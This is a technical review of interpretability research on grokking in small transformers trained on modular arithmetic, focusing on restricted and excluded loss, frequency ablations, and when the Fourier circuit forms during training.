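| What remains of the logits | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 key-frequency components | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Five fitted cosines | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ten sum terms and the constant | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ |

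The five-cosine version is the most demanding because it describes all 113³ logits (about 1.44 million) with only five free weights. It explains 95% of their variance. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* rechecked the same saved network and found that the key frequencies explain 96.9% of the variance after subtracting each pair's mean logit. The two shares are close, so the five weights seem to capture nearly everything the key frequencies contribute.

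The 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ in the last row is almost certainly a rounding artefact. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest nonzero loss for a single pair is 1.19209 × 10⁻⁷, and dividing that by 113 gives 1.0549 × 10⁻⁹, exactly the figure Balcells printed. All pairs with the same remainder share one restricted loss, so he would get this average in 32-bit arithmetic if the loss rounded to zero for 112 remainders and to that smallest nonzero value for one. His loss function is meant to use higher precision, but the notebook ran on an Apple graphics processor, where PyTorch does not support 64-bit numbers. Rounding may also explain why his starting loss is below the 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ that the paper and the 2026 recheck report.

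Losses below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ round to zero in this way, so the true loss for the ten sum terms could be that high. The replication therefore supports the claim that the ten terms are sufficient, but it does not show that their loss is a hundred times lower than that of the full logits, or much lower than that of the paper's 40 components.

### Why deleting part of the logits can help

Deleting part of a network's output can lower its loss if that part acts as noise. When a network is confident, its loss on a pair is roughly e^(−d), where d is the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer. Two pairs that each have a lead of 16 have an average loss of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. If noise changes the leads to 13 and 19, the average lead is still 16, but the average loss is ten times higher, because the pair with the smaller lead contributes nearly all of it. Deleting the noise brings the loss back down.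 A likely source of noise is the ReLU neurons, which can only approximate the products in Fourier multiplication and so produce some unwanted waves.

The ten-term version also has a built-in advantage, because projecting onto waves in a+b averages the logits over pairs with the same right answer. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits cannot exceed the average of the original losses. This is true even of a network that has learned nothing. Only the next step, dropping the other 51 frequencies, can raise the loss.

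The same reasoning helps estimate the true ten-term loss, which was obscured by rounding. The five-cosine logits are an average of the ten-term logits over all ways of shifting a+b and c by the same amount, so their loss cannot be higher than the ten-term loss. If the paper's figure of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the five-cosine loss is accurate, the true ten-term loss is at least that, and probably not much more.

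The 40-component version does not average over pairs with the same remainder, so it is not guaranteed to lower the loss. Its 70% improvement is therefore better evidence that the deleted components were mostly noise.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) measured where the noise was in a similar transformer trained at modulus 97. They split the logits into key frequencies, non-key frequencies and a residual, which is what remains after subtracting all the frequencies. On addition, dropping the residual halved the loss, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. Dropping the non-key frequencies changed the loss by less than 1%.

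### What such small losses mean

The average loss over 12,769 pairs is 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, which adds up to about 0.0009. Even if one pair accounted for that whole total, its correct answer would still have a probability above 99.9%. The key frequencies are therefore sufficient on every pair.

The ratio between two tiny losses means much less. Making five equal cosines 10% taller would cut their loss from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ without changing any answers. The improvement from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ amounts to adding 1.2 logit units to a lead of about 16. The more important comparison is with a lookup table of all pairs, whose restricted loss would be 3.1.

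The key frequencies can leave part of the logits unexplained even when the restricted loss is small. In the main network, 3% to 5% of the variance in the logits lies outside these frequencies. That remainder changes how confident the network is, but not which answer it gives.

### Removing the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues ran both ablations on the four networks that they trained with other random seeds:

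| Seed | Key frequencies | Full logits | Key frequencies removed | All others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing three or four of the 56 frequencies destroys performance, while removing all the others slightly improves it. The main network behaves the same way. Removing the ten directions in the neuron activations that W_L uses raised its loss to 5.27.

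Nanda and colleagues do not specify which pairs they used for the ablated losses of the four seeds. If they used only test pairs, the high losses would not rule out a leftover table of memorized training pairs, since such a table would not help on unseen pairs. Their excluded loss for the main network addresses this possibility because it uses training pairs. It rises during training and then levels off instead of falling back to the training loss.

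All four losses with the key frequencies removed are above the chance loss of 4.73. The logits that remain still favour some answers over others, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the right answer, so they often put high probability on wrong ones. If they behaved like random numbers with standard deviation σ, the expected loss would be roughly

ln 113 + σ²/2

A standard deviation of 1.9 logit units would give a loss of 6.5, and seed 2 would need nearly twice as much noise.

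Furuta and colleagues' measurements on addition fit this explanation. Chance loss at their modulus is ln 97, or 4.575. With only the non-key frequencies left, the loss was 4.576, so those frequencies carried almost no information and added almost no noise. With only the residual left, the loss was 5.385. The residual also raised the loss of their intact network. A loss above chance is therefore no stronger evidence that the key frequencies are necessary than a loss at chance, because the excess only reflects noise in what remains.

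### Removing one frequency at a time

The network needs its key frequencies as a group, but it can lose any one of them and still answer most pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues deleted each of the 56 frequencies from the main network's logits in turn. Deleting any of the five key frequencies clearly raised the loss, while deleting any other did not raise it.

Balcells gives figures for a related test that removes neurons' contributions instead of logit components. He first reduced the activation of each neuron in the five clusters to waves at that neuron's key frequency. He then left out one cluster at a time when adding up the logits. He kept the 79 neurons outside the clusters. Because they also respond to the key frequencies, some of the removed frequency may have survived.

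The table compares his losses with those predicted by the five-cosine formula. The prediction uses an average cosine height of 6.8 and the relative strengths that Nanda and colleagues measured in the neuron signals, where frequencies 42 and 52 are about 1.5 times as strong as the other three. The middle columns show which wrong answer comes closest when all cosines have height 1.

| Frequency removed | Error of the closest wrong answer | Right answer's lead over it | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
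|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±22 | 1.46 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | ±24 | 1.44 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | ±48 | 0.99 | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | ±39 | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | ±16 | 0.76 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

The predictions rank the five frequencies in the right order, and each unrounded prediction is within a factor of two of the measured loss. Neither the strengths nor the height comes from these removal experiments, so the agreement is further evidence that the logits are close to a sum of five cosines.

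Frequency 52 matters most because it is the only one that lowers the highest false peak of the profile S(x), which occurs at an error of 16. Removing it lowers the right answer's score from 5 to 4 and raises the false peak from 2.59 to 3.24, so the right answer's lead shrinks from 2.41 to 0.76.

Even then, the network still answers most pairs correctly. When it answers a pair wrongly, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or 0.69. With an average loss of 0.024, at most 3.5% of the answers can be wrong. The network needs every key frequency to reach its very low loss, but it can answer most pairs correctly with any one of them removed.

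### Later work on addition

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general result, but little of it repeats both ablations. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricted the logits to the five strongest frequencies of W_L in networks whose design speeds up grokking. It concluded that these networks rely on the same Fourier solution as earlier ones.

Other networks can have fewer key frequencies than the main one. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer with only two, 1 and 12. A fixed rule such as "keep the top five" would therefore include frequencies that some networks do not use.

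The list of key frequencies also depends on which matrix is used to choose them. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* identifies the main network's sixth embedding frequency as 31, which W_L reads only weakly. A list based on the embedding alone would have included it. The paper also reports six more networks trained with the original settings, and selects the five strongest embedding frequencies in each. It does not ablate their logits, so the runs do not show how many of those 30 frequencies the networks used.

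### Subtraction

Subtraction looks like a small variation on addition. Since a−b is the same as a+(−b), a network could use the same waves and reverse the sign of the sine for b. Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding was indeed about as sparse as for addition. The key frequencies nevertheless failed the sufficiency test:

| Part of the logits kept | Loss on addition | Loss on subtraction |
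|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and non-key frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Non-key frequencies and residual | 5.4 | 21.9 |

On subtraction, the key frequencies are necessary but not sufficient. Removing them raises the loss to 21.9, while keeping only them gives a loss of 0.71, millions of times higher than that of the full logits.

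Furuta and colleagues point to what they call dependent frequencies, which are non-key frequencies that make the restricted loss worse when one of them is removed. But their threshold for a worse loss is an increase of only 10⁻⁹, and the table suggests that these frequencies explain little of the failure. Removing all the non-key frequencies together raises the loss only to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Adding them all back to the key frequencies improves the loss only from 0.71 to 0.56.

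Most of the missing performance is in the residual. A complete two-dimensional Fourier transform would leave no residual, so the residual must consist of waves that the frequency components do not cover. These could be products of two different frequencies or waves in a single input. Adding more key frequencies would not fix the test, because the missing part does not belong to any single frequency.

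The result may not apply to every subtraction network. Furuta and colleagues report averages over three seeds, and an average of 0.71 could come from one network with a loss of about 2.1 and two that pass with losses near zero.

Another of their experiments suggests that subtraction networks work differently inside. They froze the attention and MLP weights of a grokked network and trained only a new embedding and output matrix. Frozen weights from addition sped up learning on multiplication, and vice versa. With frozen weights from subtraction, the network could not relearn even subtraction.

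In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, however, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani report that models trained on addition and subtraction together use the same Fourier spectrum for both. The failure may therefore depend on how a network was trained as well as on the operation.

### Multiplication

Networks trained on multiplication at first seemed to have no key frequencies. Furuta and colleagues found that these networks use all frequencies about equally, in both the embedding and W_L. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced this flat spectrum to the choice of waves. Nguyen trained a transformer on products modulo 113, leaving out zero but otherwise using the settings of the main addition network.

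The discrete logarithm turns this task into addition. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 112 before they repeat, so each of these numbers is 3 raised to some exponent from 0 to 111. That exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³. Their product, 243, is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 17 modulo 113.

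A network can therefore multiply by applying Fourier multiplication to the exponents. A wave in the exponent looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order, so an ordinary Fourier transform spreads it over many frequencies. Sorting the numbers by exponent first makes the wave visible again. Nguyen compared the two orders:

| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.07 | 0.58 |
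| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. In follow-up runs, Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of seeds at modulus 113. Networks at ten primes from 59 to 113 also had sparse spectra in the exponents, with four to seven key frequencies.

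The addition version of the two losses would make this network look as if it had memorised its answers, although it generalises perfectly. The sum a+b carries very little information about the product, so logits restricted to waves in a+b would do about as badly as guessing, and deleting a few of those waves would hardly change the loss.

Nguyen does not report restricted or excluded loss in the new basis, so the sparse spectrum has not yet passed the tests that addition passed. Its key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, which predict that only frequency 47 separates the right answer from its negative. The exponents of these two answers differ by 56, because 3⁵⁶ equals −1 modulo 113. Over 56 steps, the waves at frequencies 2, 8 and 56 each complete a whole number of cycles, so they give both answers the same score.

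If the network follows the algorithm exactly, deleting frequency 47 should leave every product tied with its negative. The loss would then be at least 0.69, far higher than after deleting any single frequency in the addition network. Exact ties cannot occur in addition modulo 113 because 113 is prime, so every frequency distinguishes all the answers.

### Why a test can fail

A high restricted loss can simply mean that the list of key frequencies is too short. This is probably the case for one addition network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs, for which they list only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. Cosines at these frequencies explain 64% of the variance in the logits, compared with 91% to 99% for the networks they trained on 40% to 70% or on 90% of the pairs.

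Yet the network's test loss is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which would be hard to reach with only two frequencies. With cosines of height 1, answers that are off by 3 would score 1.85, against 2 for the right answer, so reaching that loss would take a height of about 100. With the main network's five frequencies, a height of 6.8 is enough for a slightly lower loss. So the network probably uses other frequencies that the selection missed. Adding frequencies to the list in order of strength and recalculating the restricted loss each time would test this.

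Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, are harder to judge. At a dropout rate of 0.2, cosines at eight or nine key frequencies explained only 71% to 74% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed more training and that dropout encourages redundant computation. A network with redundant computation may have no short list of frequencies that is sufficient, even if it uses the same algorithm.

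The waves can also be the wrong basis for the task, as in multiplication. A typical sign is a flat spectrum in a network that generalises well. The alternative basis should come from the structure of the task, because a search through enough arbitrary orderings of the numbers could find one that makes almost any spectrum look sparser. The discrete logarithm qualifies because it follows from the rules of multiplication rather than from the trained weights.

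If neither a longer list nor a better basis helps, the network may be using a different algorithm, and excluded loss can help narrow down which one. If excluded loss stays low, the network made little use of the deleted waves, as with a lookup table. If it rises while restricted loss is also high, as on subtraction, the network depends on those waves but also on something else. Furuta and colleagues did not determine what else their subtraction networks depend on.

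## Dating the circuit during training

The main network's test loss starts to fall shortly before epoch 10,000. The Fourier circuit behind that fall could have formed at the same moment or been growing for thousands of epochs while test loss stayed high. To find out, Nanda and colleagues calculated restricted and excluded loss on copies of the network saved during training.

Knowing when the circuit forms helps explain what grokking is. One early suggestion was that a network moves at random among weight settings that fit the training data equally well until it reaches one that generalises. If so, there would be no progress to measure before the sudden improvement. If the circuit grows steadily beforehand, the improvement is the last, visible stage of a gradual process.

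### Applying the losses to saved checkpoints

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies from the finished network at every checkpoint, but refitted the sum-term coefficients each time.

Balcells's replication code loads the network at epoch 40,000 as checkpoint 400, so the checkpoints are 100 epochs apart. This spacing is short enough to date phases that last thousands of epochs.

Epoch 40,000 was a chosen endpoint, since the saved run continues to 50,000. The 2022 write-up reports a small, unexplained change at about epoch 43,000. Restricted loss and training loss fall, test loss rises, and the network begins to attend to the equals sign, which it previously ignored. The write-up uses a network from before this change.

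### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Curve | Memorisation (0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
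| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls | Falls sharply |
| Sparsity of W_E and W_L | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

The last row uses the Gini coefficient of each matrix's Fourier spectrum.

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without relying on the key frequencies. In Balcells's plot of the same run, training loss drops below 10⁻⁶ in just over 1,000 epochs.

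During circuit formation, the network keeps giving the same answers on the training pairs but changes how it computes them. Training loss stays flat while excluded loss rises, so performance depends increasingly on the key frequencies. The weights shrink at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. Once training loss is tiny, its gradient no longer outweighs weight decay, and the network moves towards a solution that achieves the same loss with smaller weights.

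The 2022 write-up gives another sign that weight decay takes over at this point. Between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, the MLP's weights shrink until they are about as large as those in the other matrices. Weight decay has this effect when matrices are multiplied together. For example, 4 and 1 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8.

During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and test loss falls. Until then, the remnants also affect the logits on unseen pairs, so a network can contain a working circuit and still have high test loss. Suppose that on an unseen pair the Fourier circuit puts the right answer's logit 8 units above a wrong answer's, while the memorised part adds 10 units to the wrong one. The wrong answer then leads by 2 units, and the loss is about 2.1. Without the memorised part, the loss would be about 0.0003.

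### An earlier dating of the same run

The 2022 write-up divided the run differently, into stages that overlap:

- memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,000
- interpolation between the two solutions, 1,000 to 9,000
- generalisation, 8,000 to 12,000
- cleaning up noise, 9,000 to 13,000
- stability, from 13,000.

The 2022 and 2023 versions differ on the third stage. The 2022 version dates the generalising circuit's rapid development to between epochs 8,000 and 12,000 because trig loss, the old name for restricted loss, falls steeply then. In the 2023 version, circuit formation ends by epoch 9,400, and most of that steep fall happens during cleanup.

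The two versions date the circuit's formation from different curves, but their measurements do not conflict. Like the 2023 paper, the 2022 write-up describes excluded loss diverging from training loss from about epoch 1,000 and concludes that the circuit develops well before grokking. The 2023 paper, in turn, reports that restricted loss falls throughout cleanup.

### Why the two losses give different dates

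Excluded loss starts to rise when the network's training performance begins to depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss becomes low only when those frequencies alone are enough to solve the task. These two events can appear far apart on a plot even if the network moves steadily from one solution to the other.

A simple calculation shows how far. Suppose a network's logits are the sum of a memorised part and a Fourier part. The memorised part raises the right answer on each training pair by m units, and the Fourier part contains only key-frequency sum terms. Let Q be the sum, over the 112 wrong answers, of e^(−d), where d is the Fourier part's lead over that answer. If the small overlap between the memorised part and the key frequencies is ignored, the three losses satisfy:

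- training loss T: e^T − 1 = Q e^(−m)
- restricted loss R: e^R − 1 = Q
- excluded loss E: e^E − 1 = 112 e^(−m)

Multiplying the last two lines gives

(e^E − 1)(e^R − 1) = 112 (e^T − 1)

With training loss fixed, one of the two losses can therefore rise only if the other falls. The table holds training loss at 10⁻⁶ and reduces the memorised lead in four equal steps while the Fourier part grows to compensate:

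| Memorised lead m | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 | 0.000001 | 4.73 |
| 13.9 | 0.0001 | 0.74 |
| 9.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 4.73 | 0.000001 |

In the first step, excluded loss rises a hundredfold while restricted loss falls only from 4.73 to 0.74, so on a logarithmic axis nearly all the change appears to be in excluded loss. In the last step, restricted loss falls a hundredfold while excluded loss looks almost level. A logarithmic plot of one steady change would therefore show an early rise in excluded loss and a late fall in restricted loss, much like the published curves.

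The calculation also gives a reason to treat the plateau in excluded loss at epoch 9,400 as weak evidence that the circuit was complete. Excluded loss has a ceiling near chance level, apart from any noise in the remaining logits. Near that ceiling, it can appear to have levelled off on a logarithmic plot while the memorised part is still shrinking and the Fourier part is still growing.

### Did the circuit form well before grokking?

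Nanda and colleagues write that "the circuit is formed *well before* grokking occurs". The claim can be checked against each loss, taking epoch 9,400 as the start of grokking:

| Event | Epoch | Relative to the start of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss starts to rise | 1,400 | 8,000 earlier |
| Restricted loss starts its steep fall | about 8,000 | about 1,400 earlier |
| Restricted loss ends its steep fall | about 12,000 | about 2,600 later |
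| Test loss falls below 10⁻⁶ | about 14,000 | about 4,600 later |

The circuit clearly begins to form well before grokking. It is much less clear that it has finished forming by then, because the model's performance using only the key frequencies is still improving after test loss begins to fall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the circuit as growing gradually during the plateau in test loss. This is a weaker claim than saying the circuit is complete before grokking, and it is consistent with both the restricted and excluded loss curves.

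The weaker claim is still evidence against a purely random search, because a random walk would not be expected to make the network steadily more dependent on the same five frequencies for 8,000 epochs. Restricted loss would be less convincing on its own, since it starts to fall steeply only shortly before test loss does.

### Checks on other networks

Nanda and colleagues also plotted restricted loss, but not excluded loss, for their four other seeds. In each run, restricted loss starts to fall before test loss does. All five networks finish memorising at about epoch 1,400, but the later phases begin and end at different times. Without excluded loss for the other seeds, the evidence that circuit formation starts as early as epoch 1,400 comes mainly from the main network. The repeated runs support the shorter lead of restricted loss over test loss.

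They also plotted excluded loss for one two-layer transformer, where it rises fairly smoothly before grokking. The circuit is harder to date in two-layer networks because slingshots, sudden spikes in the loss, interrupt training. Nanda and colleagues also produced slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss at lower precision. According to the 2022 write-up, training pairs whose loss rounds to zero stop influencing the updates.

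Nanda and colleagues trained one network without weight decay, and its excluded loss did not rise. This network is a control for training time. Long training after memorisation is not enough to make a network depend on a few frequencies. However, Nanda and colleagues do not specify how they chose which frequencies to remove from a network that never formed a circuit.

The strength of weight decay also affects when networks grok. With the standard setting of 1, they took about 5,000 to 10,000 epochs. The paper's text gives about 3,000 epochs for a setting of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3. Those two figures are probably swapped, because the same passage states that weaker weight decay slows grokking.

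Two other curves are less useful for dating the circuit than they appear. Restricted loss on the training pairs matches restricted loss on the test pairs, as the 2022 write-up also reports, but this would happen in any network, so it cannot show when the circuit formed. Restricted accuracy rises before test accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues interpret as the network learning to generalise before it removes the noise. However, the lookup-table calculation showed that memorisation could cause an early rise in this curve.

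### Watching the weights instead

The weights provide evidence that does not depend on editing the logits. According to the 2022 write-up, the embedding's spectrum starts to become sparse well before test performance improves. However, later layers may make little use of a frequency in the embedding, as with 31, the sixth frequency in the main network's embedding. Frequencies 25 and 31 were still competing between epochs 12,000 and 14,000, long after the circuit had started to affect the training loss.

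The Gini coefficient is a good measure of cleanup but a poor measure of when the circuit first appears, because it rises sharply only during cleanup. It measures how concentrated the spectrum is, so it stays low while the key frequencies grow alongside many others and rises when the others disappear. It therefore gives a later date for the circuit than either loss does.

Nanda and colleagues also fitted the five functions cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to the logits at each checkpoint and plotted their coefficients, which most directly measure the size of the Fourier part of the output. The coefficients grow over training, and their curves bend at about the same points as the other curves.

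Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted new readouts to hidden activations, and these readouts generalised thousands of updates before the networks did. This result also supports the general picture of hidden progress.

### Choosing the frequencies in hindsight

Both losses use the key frequencies identified at the end of training, so they can miss frequencies that the network used only earlier. If a network used frequency 20 for a while and then stopped, removing the five final frequencies would not reveal that. Restricted loss would also be high at a checkpoint where the network solved the task with a different set of frequencies.

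Choosing the key frequencies from the trained network could also exaggerate early progress. Some of the 56 frequencies will be stronger than others by chance at the start of training, and those may be the most likely to end up in the final circuit. Looking back only at the frequencies that did would then make the early network seem better organised than it was. This cannot easily explain the main result, though. Excluded loss falls with training loss during memorisation, so any early advantage the five key frequencies had was not yet contributing much to performance, and the long rise in excluded loss comes afterwards.

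Taking the maximum excluded loss over all 56 frequencies is a more direct reply, although Nanda and colleagues do not show the curves for this version. The maximum itself adds little bias, because removing any single frequency from a lookup table of the training pairs would raise the table's tiny loss by only about 10%. The method still assumes that the right waves are waves in a+b, which researchers learned by studying trained networks.

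There is no comparable reply for restricted loss, because computing it requires choosing which frequencies to keep. One could choose the strongest frequencies in W_L separately at each checkpoint. If restricted loss then fell much earlier than with the fixed list, the network must have had a working solution at frequencies it later dropped.

### Logarithmic axes and growing logits

Balcells plots the training curves on a logarithmic loss axis, as is usual for grokking. On this axis, a rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ takes up as much space as one from 0.01 to 1, but at a loss of 10⁻⁴ the network still assigns almost all probability to the correct answer. An early rise in excluded loss therefore means that the key frequencies contribute to the network's confidence, and it can happen long before accuracy depends on them.

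On a linear axis, restricted loss would appear to change first, because in the table of mixed solutions it drops by 4 units in the first step while excluded loss rises by only 0.0001. A logarithmic axis is better for detecting a circuit's first contribution, since equal distances on it correspond roughly to equal changes in the logits when losses are small. Accuracy after removing the key frequencies would show when the network starts to depend on them.

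Changes in the overall size of the logits are a separate problem. Nanda and colleagues point out that once a network answers everything correctly, the easiest way to lower its loss is to scale up its logits. Doubling the height of five equal cosines from 3.4 to 6.8, for example, cuts restricted loss from about 0.001 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Some of the steep fall between epochs 8,000 and 12,000 could therefore come from an existing circuit growing stronger.

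The rise in excluded loss is harder to explain by uniform scaling of the logits. If all the logits of a memorising network grew by the same factor, excluded loss would fall. If they all shrank, excluded loss would rise, but so would training loss, which stays flat during circuit formation. The Fourier part of the logits must therefore have grown relative to the rest.

### Why the Fourier circuit replaces memorisation

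The losses track the shift from one solution to another but do not explain why it happens. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposed an influential explanation. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Memorising more pairs requires larger weights, whereas the size of the weights a general solution needs hardly changes with the size of the training set. Above some critical amount of data, the general solution is more efficient, so weight decay favours it even though the network memorised the training pairs first.

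Barez and colleagues note in their survey that the same work confirmed two predictions of the explanation. In ungrokking, a network that already generalises loses that ability when it continues training on too little data. In semi-grokking, a network trained near the critical amount of data generalises late and only partly. Both results support the idea of competing circuits, but they concern which circuit dominates and do not establish the epoch at which it first appears.

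### Competition between frequencies

In 2026, He and colleagues looked for the origin of the circuit much earlier in training. They studied how a single neuron comes to specialise in one frequency. At the start, the neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has an amplitude α and a phase φ in the input weights, and an amplitude β and a phase ψ in the output weights.

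A neuron that multiplies two waves with phase φ produces a sum term with phase 2φ. Its output weights read this term best when ψ equals 2φ, so the mismatch that matters is D = 2φ − ψ. For neurons that square their inputs, with small weights and all pairs in the training set, the amplitudes and the mismatch change approximately as follows, where p is the modulus:

- growth rate of α = 2p α β cos D
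- growth rate of β = p α² cos D
- rate of change of D = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

Waves with large amplitudes and a small mismatch grow fastest. At equal amplitudes, a wave with a 60° mismatch initially grows half as fast as an aligned one, because the cosine of 60° is one half. Growth also speeds up alignment, so a small initial advantage compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency gets its ticket at initialisation.

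They also dated the stages of grokking in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 75% of the pairs at modulus 23, with a weight decay of 2. Instead of the two losses, they tracked how well the phases were aligned, how strongly each neuron concentrated on one frequency, and the size of the weights:

| Stage | Steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 2,200 | Weights grow, and a noisy Fourier pattern appears |
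| First generalisation stage | 2,200 to about 10,000 | Weights keep growing, unneeded frequencies shrink, test loss falls sharply |
| Second generalisation stage | from about 10,000 | Weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps towards 100% |

Here the Fourier pattern is already visible when memorisation ends, which is earlier than circuit formation starts in the main network. Test loss falls as soon as the network begins to remove the other frequencies, so there is no long stage in which the circuit grows while test loss stays flat. The weights grow during the first generalisation stage, whereas in the main network they shrink during circuit formation.

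The step numbers cannot be compared directly, because the modulus, architecture and share of training data all differ. Test accuracy also means something different at this stage. It was already about 70% at the end of memorisation, but only because the network treats a and b identically and so gets the mirror image of every training pair right. It failed completely on test pairs whose mirror image was not in the training set. The weights therefore contained a Fourier pattern before the network could generalise at all, which is a good reason to measure the pattern's effect on the output as well.

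Memorisation happened in two steps. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on the remaining training pairs had dropped to zero. It learned those pairs later. Treating memorisation as a single phase can therefore obscure changes that the average training loss does not show.

### Deriving the frequencies from the data

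He and colleagues start by writing the weights as waves, which assumes that waves are the right description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. For each value of the first input a, it tabulates how often each second input b occurs with each answer c. If the data include every pair of inputs, each b in a table goes with exactly one answer, and raising a by 1 shifts all the answers by one place. A shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency, so the main terms of the gradient act on each frequency separately.

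In this approximation, a wave appears in three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. Each of its three amplitudes grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. Halving all three amplitudes cuts growth to a quarter but decay only to a half. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold strength below which waves die out and above which they grow.

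They tested this at modulus 113 with 2,000 neurons, training on 80% of the pairs and giving 10% of the training pairs random labels:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all the labels, including the random ones, but scores zero on test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all the labels and generalises |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and forgets the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to converge |

Most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew were concentrated on one frequency, and they grew as accuracy improved. An experiment of this kind is poorly suited to showing whether a circuit can grow unseen during a long plateau, because Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised immediately, without such a plateau, at the same 80% share of the data. This weakens the apparent conflict between these results and a circuit that forms well before grokking.

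Both accounts are strongest at the start of training, when the weights are small. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training. The two papers help explain why waves appear and which ones survive, but the restricted and excluded losses give more direct evidence of when those waves begin to affect the answers.

### Predicting the date in advance

None of these measurements has yet predicted when a network will grok. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for forecasting the transition. Barez and colleagues find the same limitation across the field, where researchers usually analyse a finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. The local learning coefficient, which estimates how flat the loss surface is around the current weights, requires no knowledge of the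 algorithm, but researchers have so far matched its changes to known events only after training.

Researchers are closer to predicting which frequencies will become dominant than when the circuit will form. Wang and colleagues ran their simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights, using modulus 7 and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there were only three possible frequencies. The test was small and did not predict when the circuit would form.

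During training, researchers could track the version of excluded loss that checks all 56 frequencies, because it does not need the finished network. To forecast grokking with it, they would have to decide beforehand how large a rise counts as a warning and how long afterwards grokking should occur, then test the rule on new seeds. A fixed delay after memorisation would not predict grokking, because all five of Nanda and colleagues' networks had memorised their training pairs by about epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times.

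## Which steps of the algorithm the losses cannot test

Restricted and excluded loss can help determine when the key frequencies start to affect the output, but they cannot establish how a network produces that output. Both losses are computed by editing only the final logits, so two networks with identical logits have identical losses, even if they compute those logits differently.

### What correct addition already implies

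Any logits that depend on a and b only through the remainder of a+b consist of a constant and sum terms, whatever produced them. Finding sum terms in the logits therefore does not show that the network used trigonometry.

To prove this, let g_c(s) be the logit of answer c on every pair whose sum leaves the remainder s. Like any function of a number from 0 to 112, it is a constant plus a sum of waves:

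g_c(s) = M(c) + Σ over k = 1 to 56 of [ A_k(c) cos(w_k s) + B_k(c) sin(w_k s) ]

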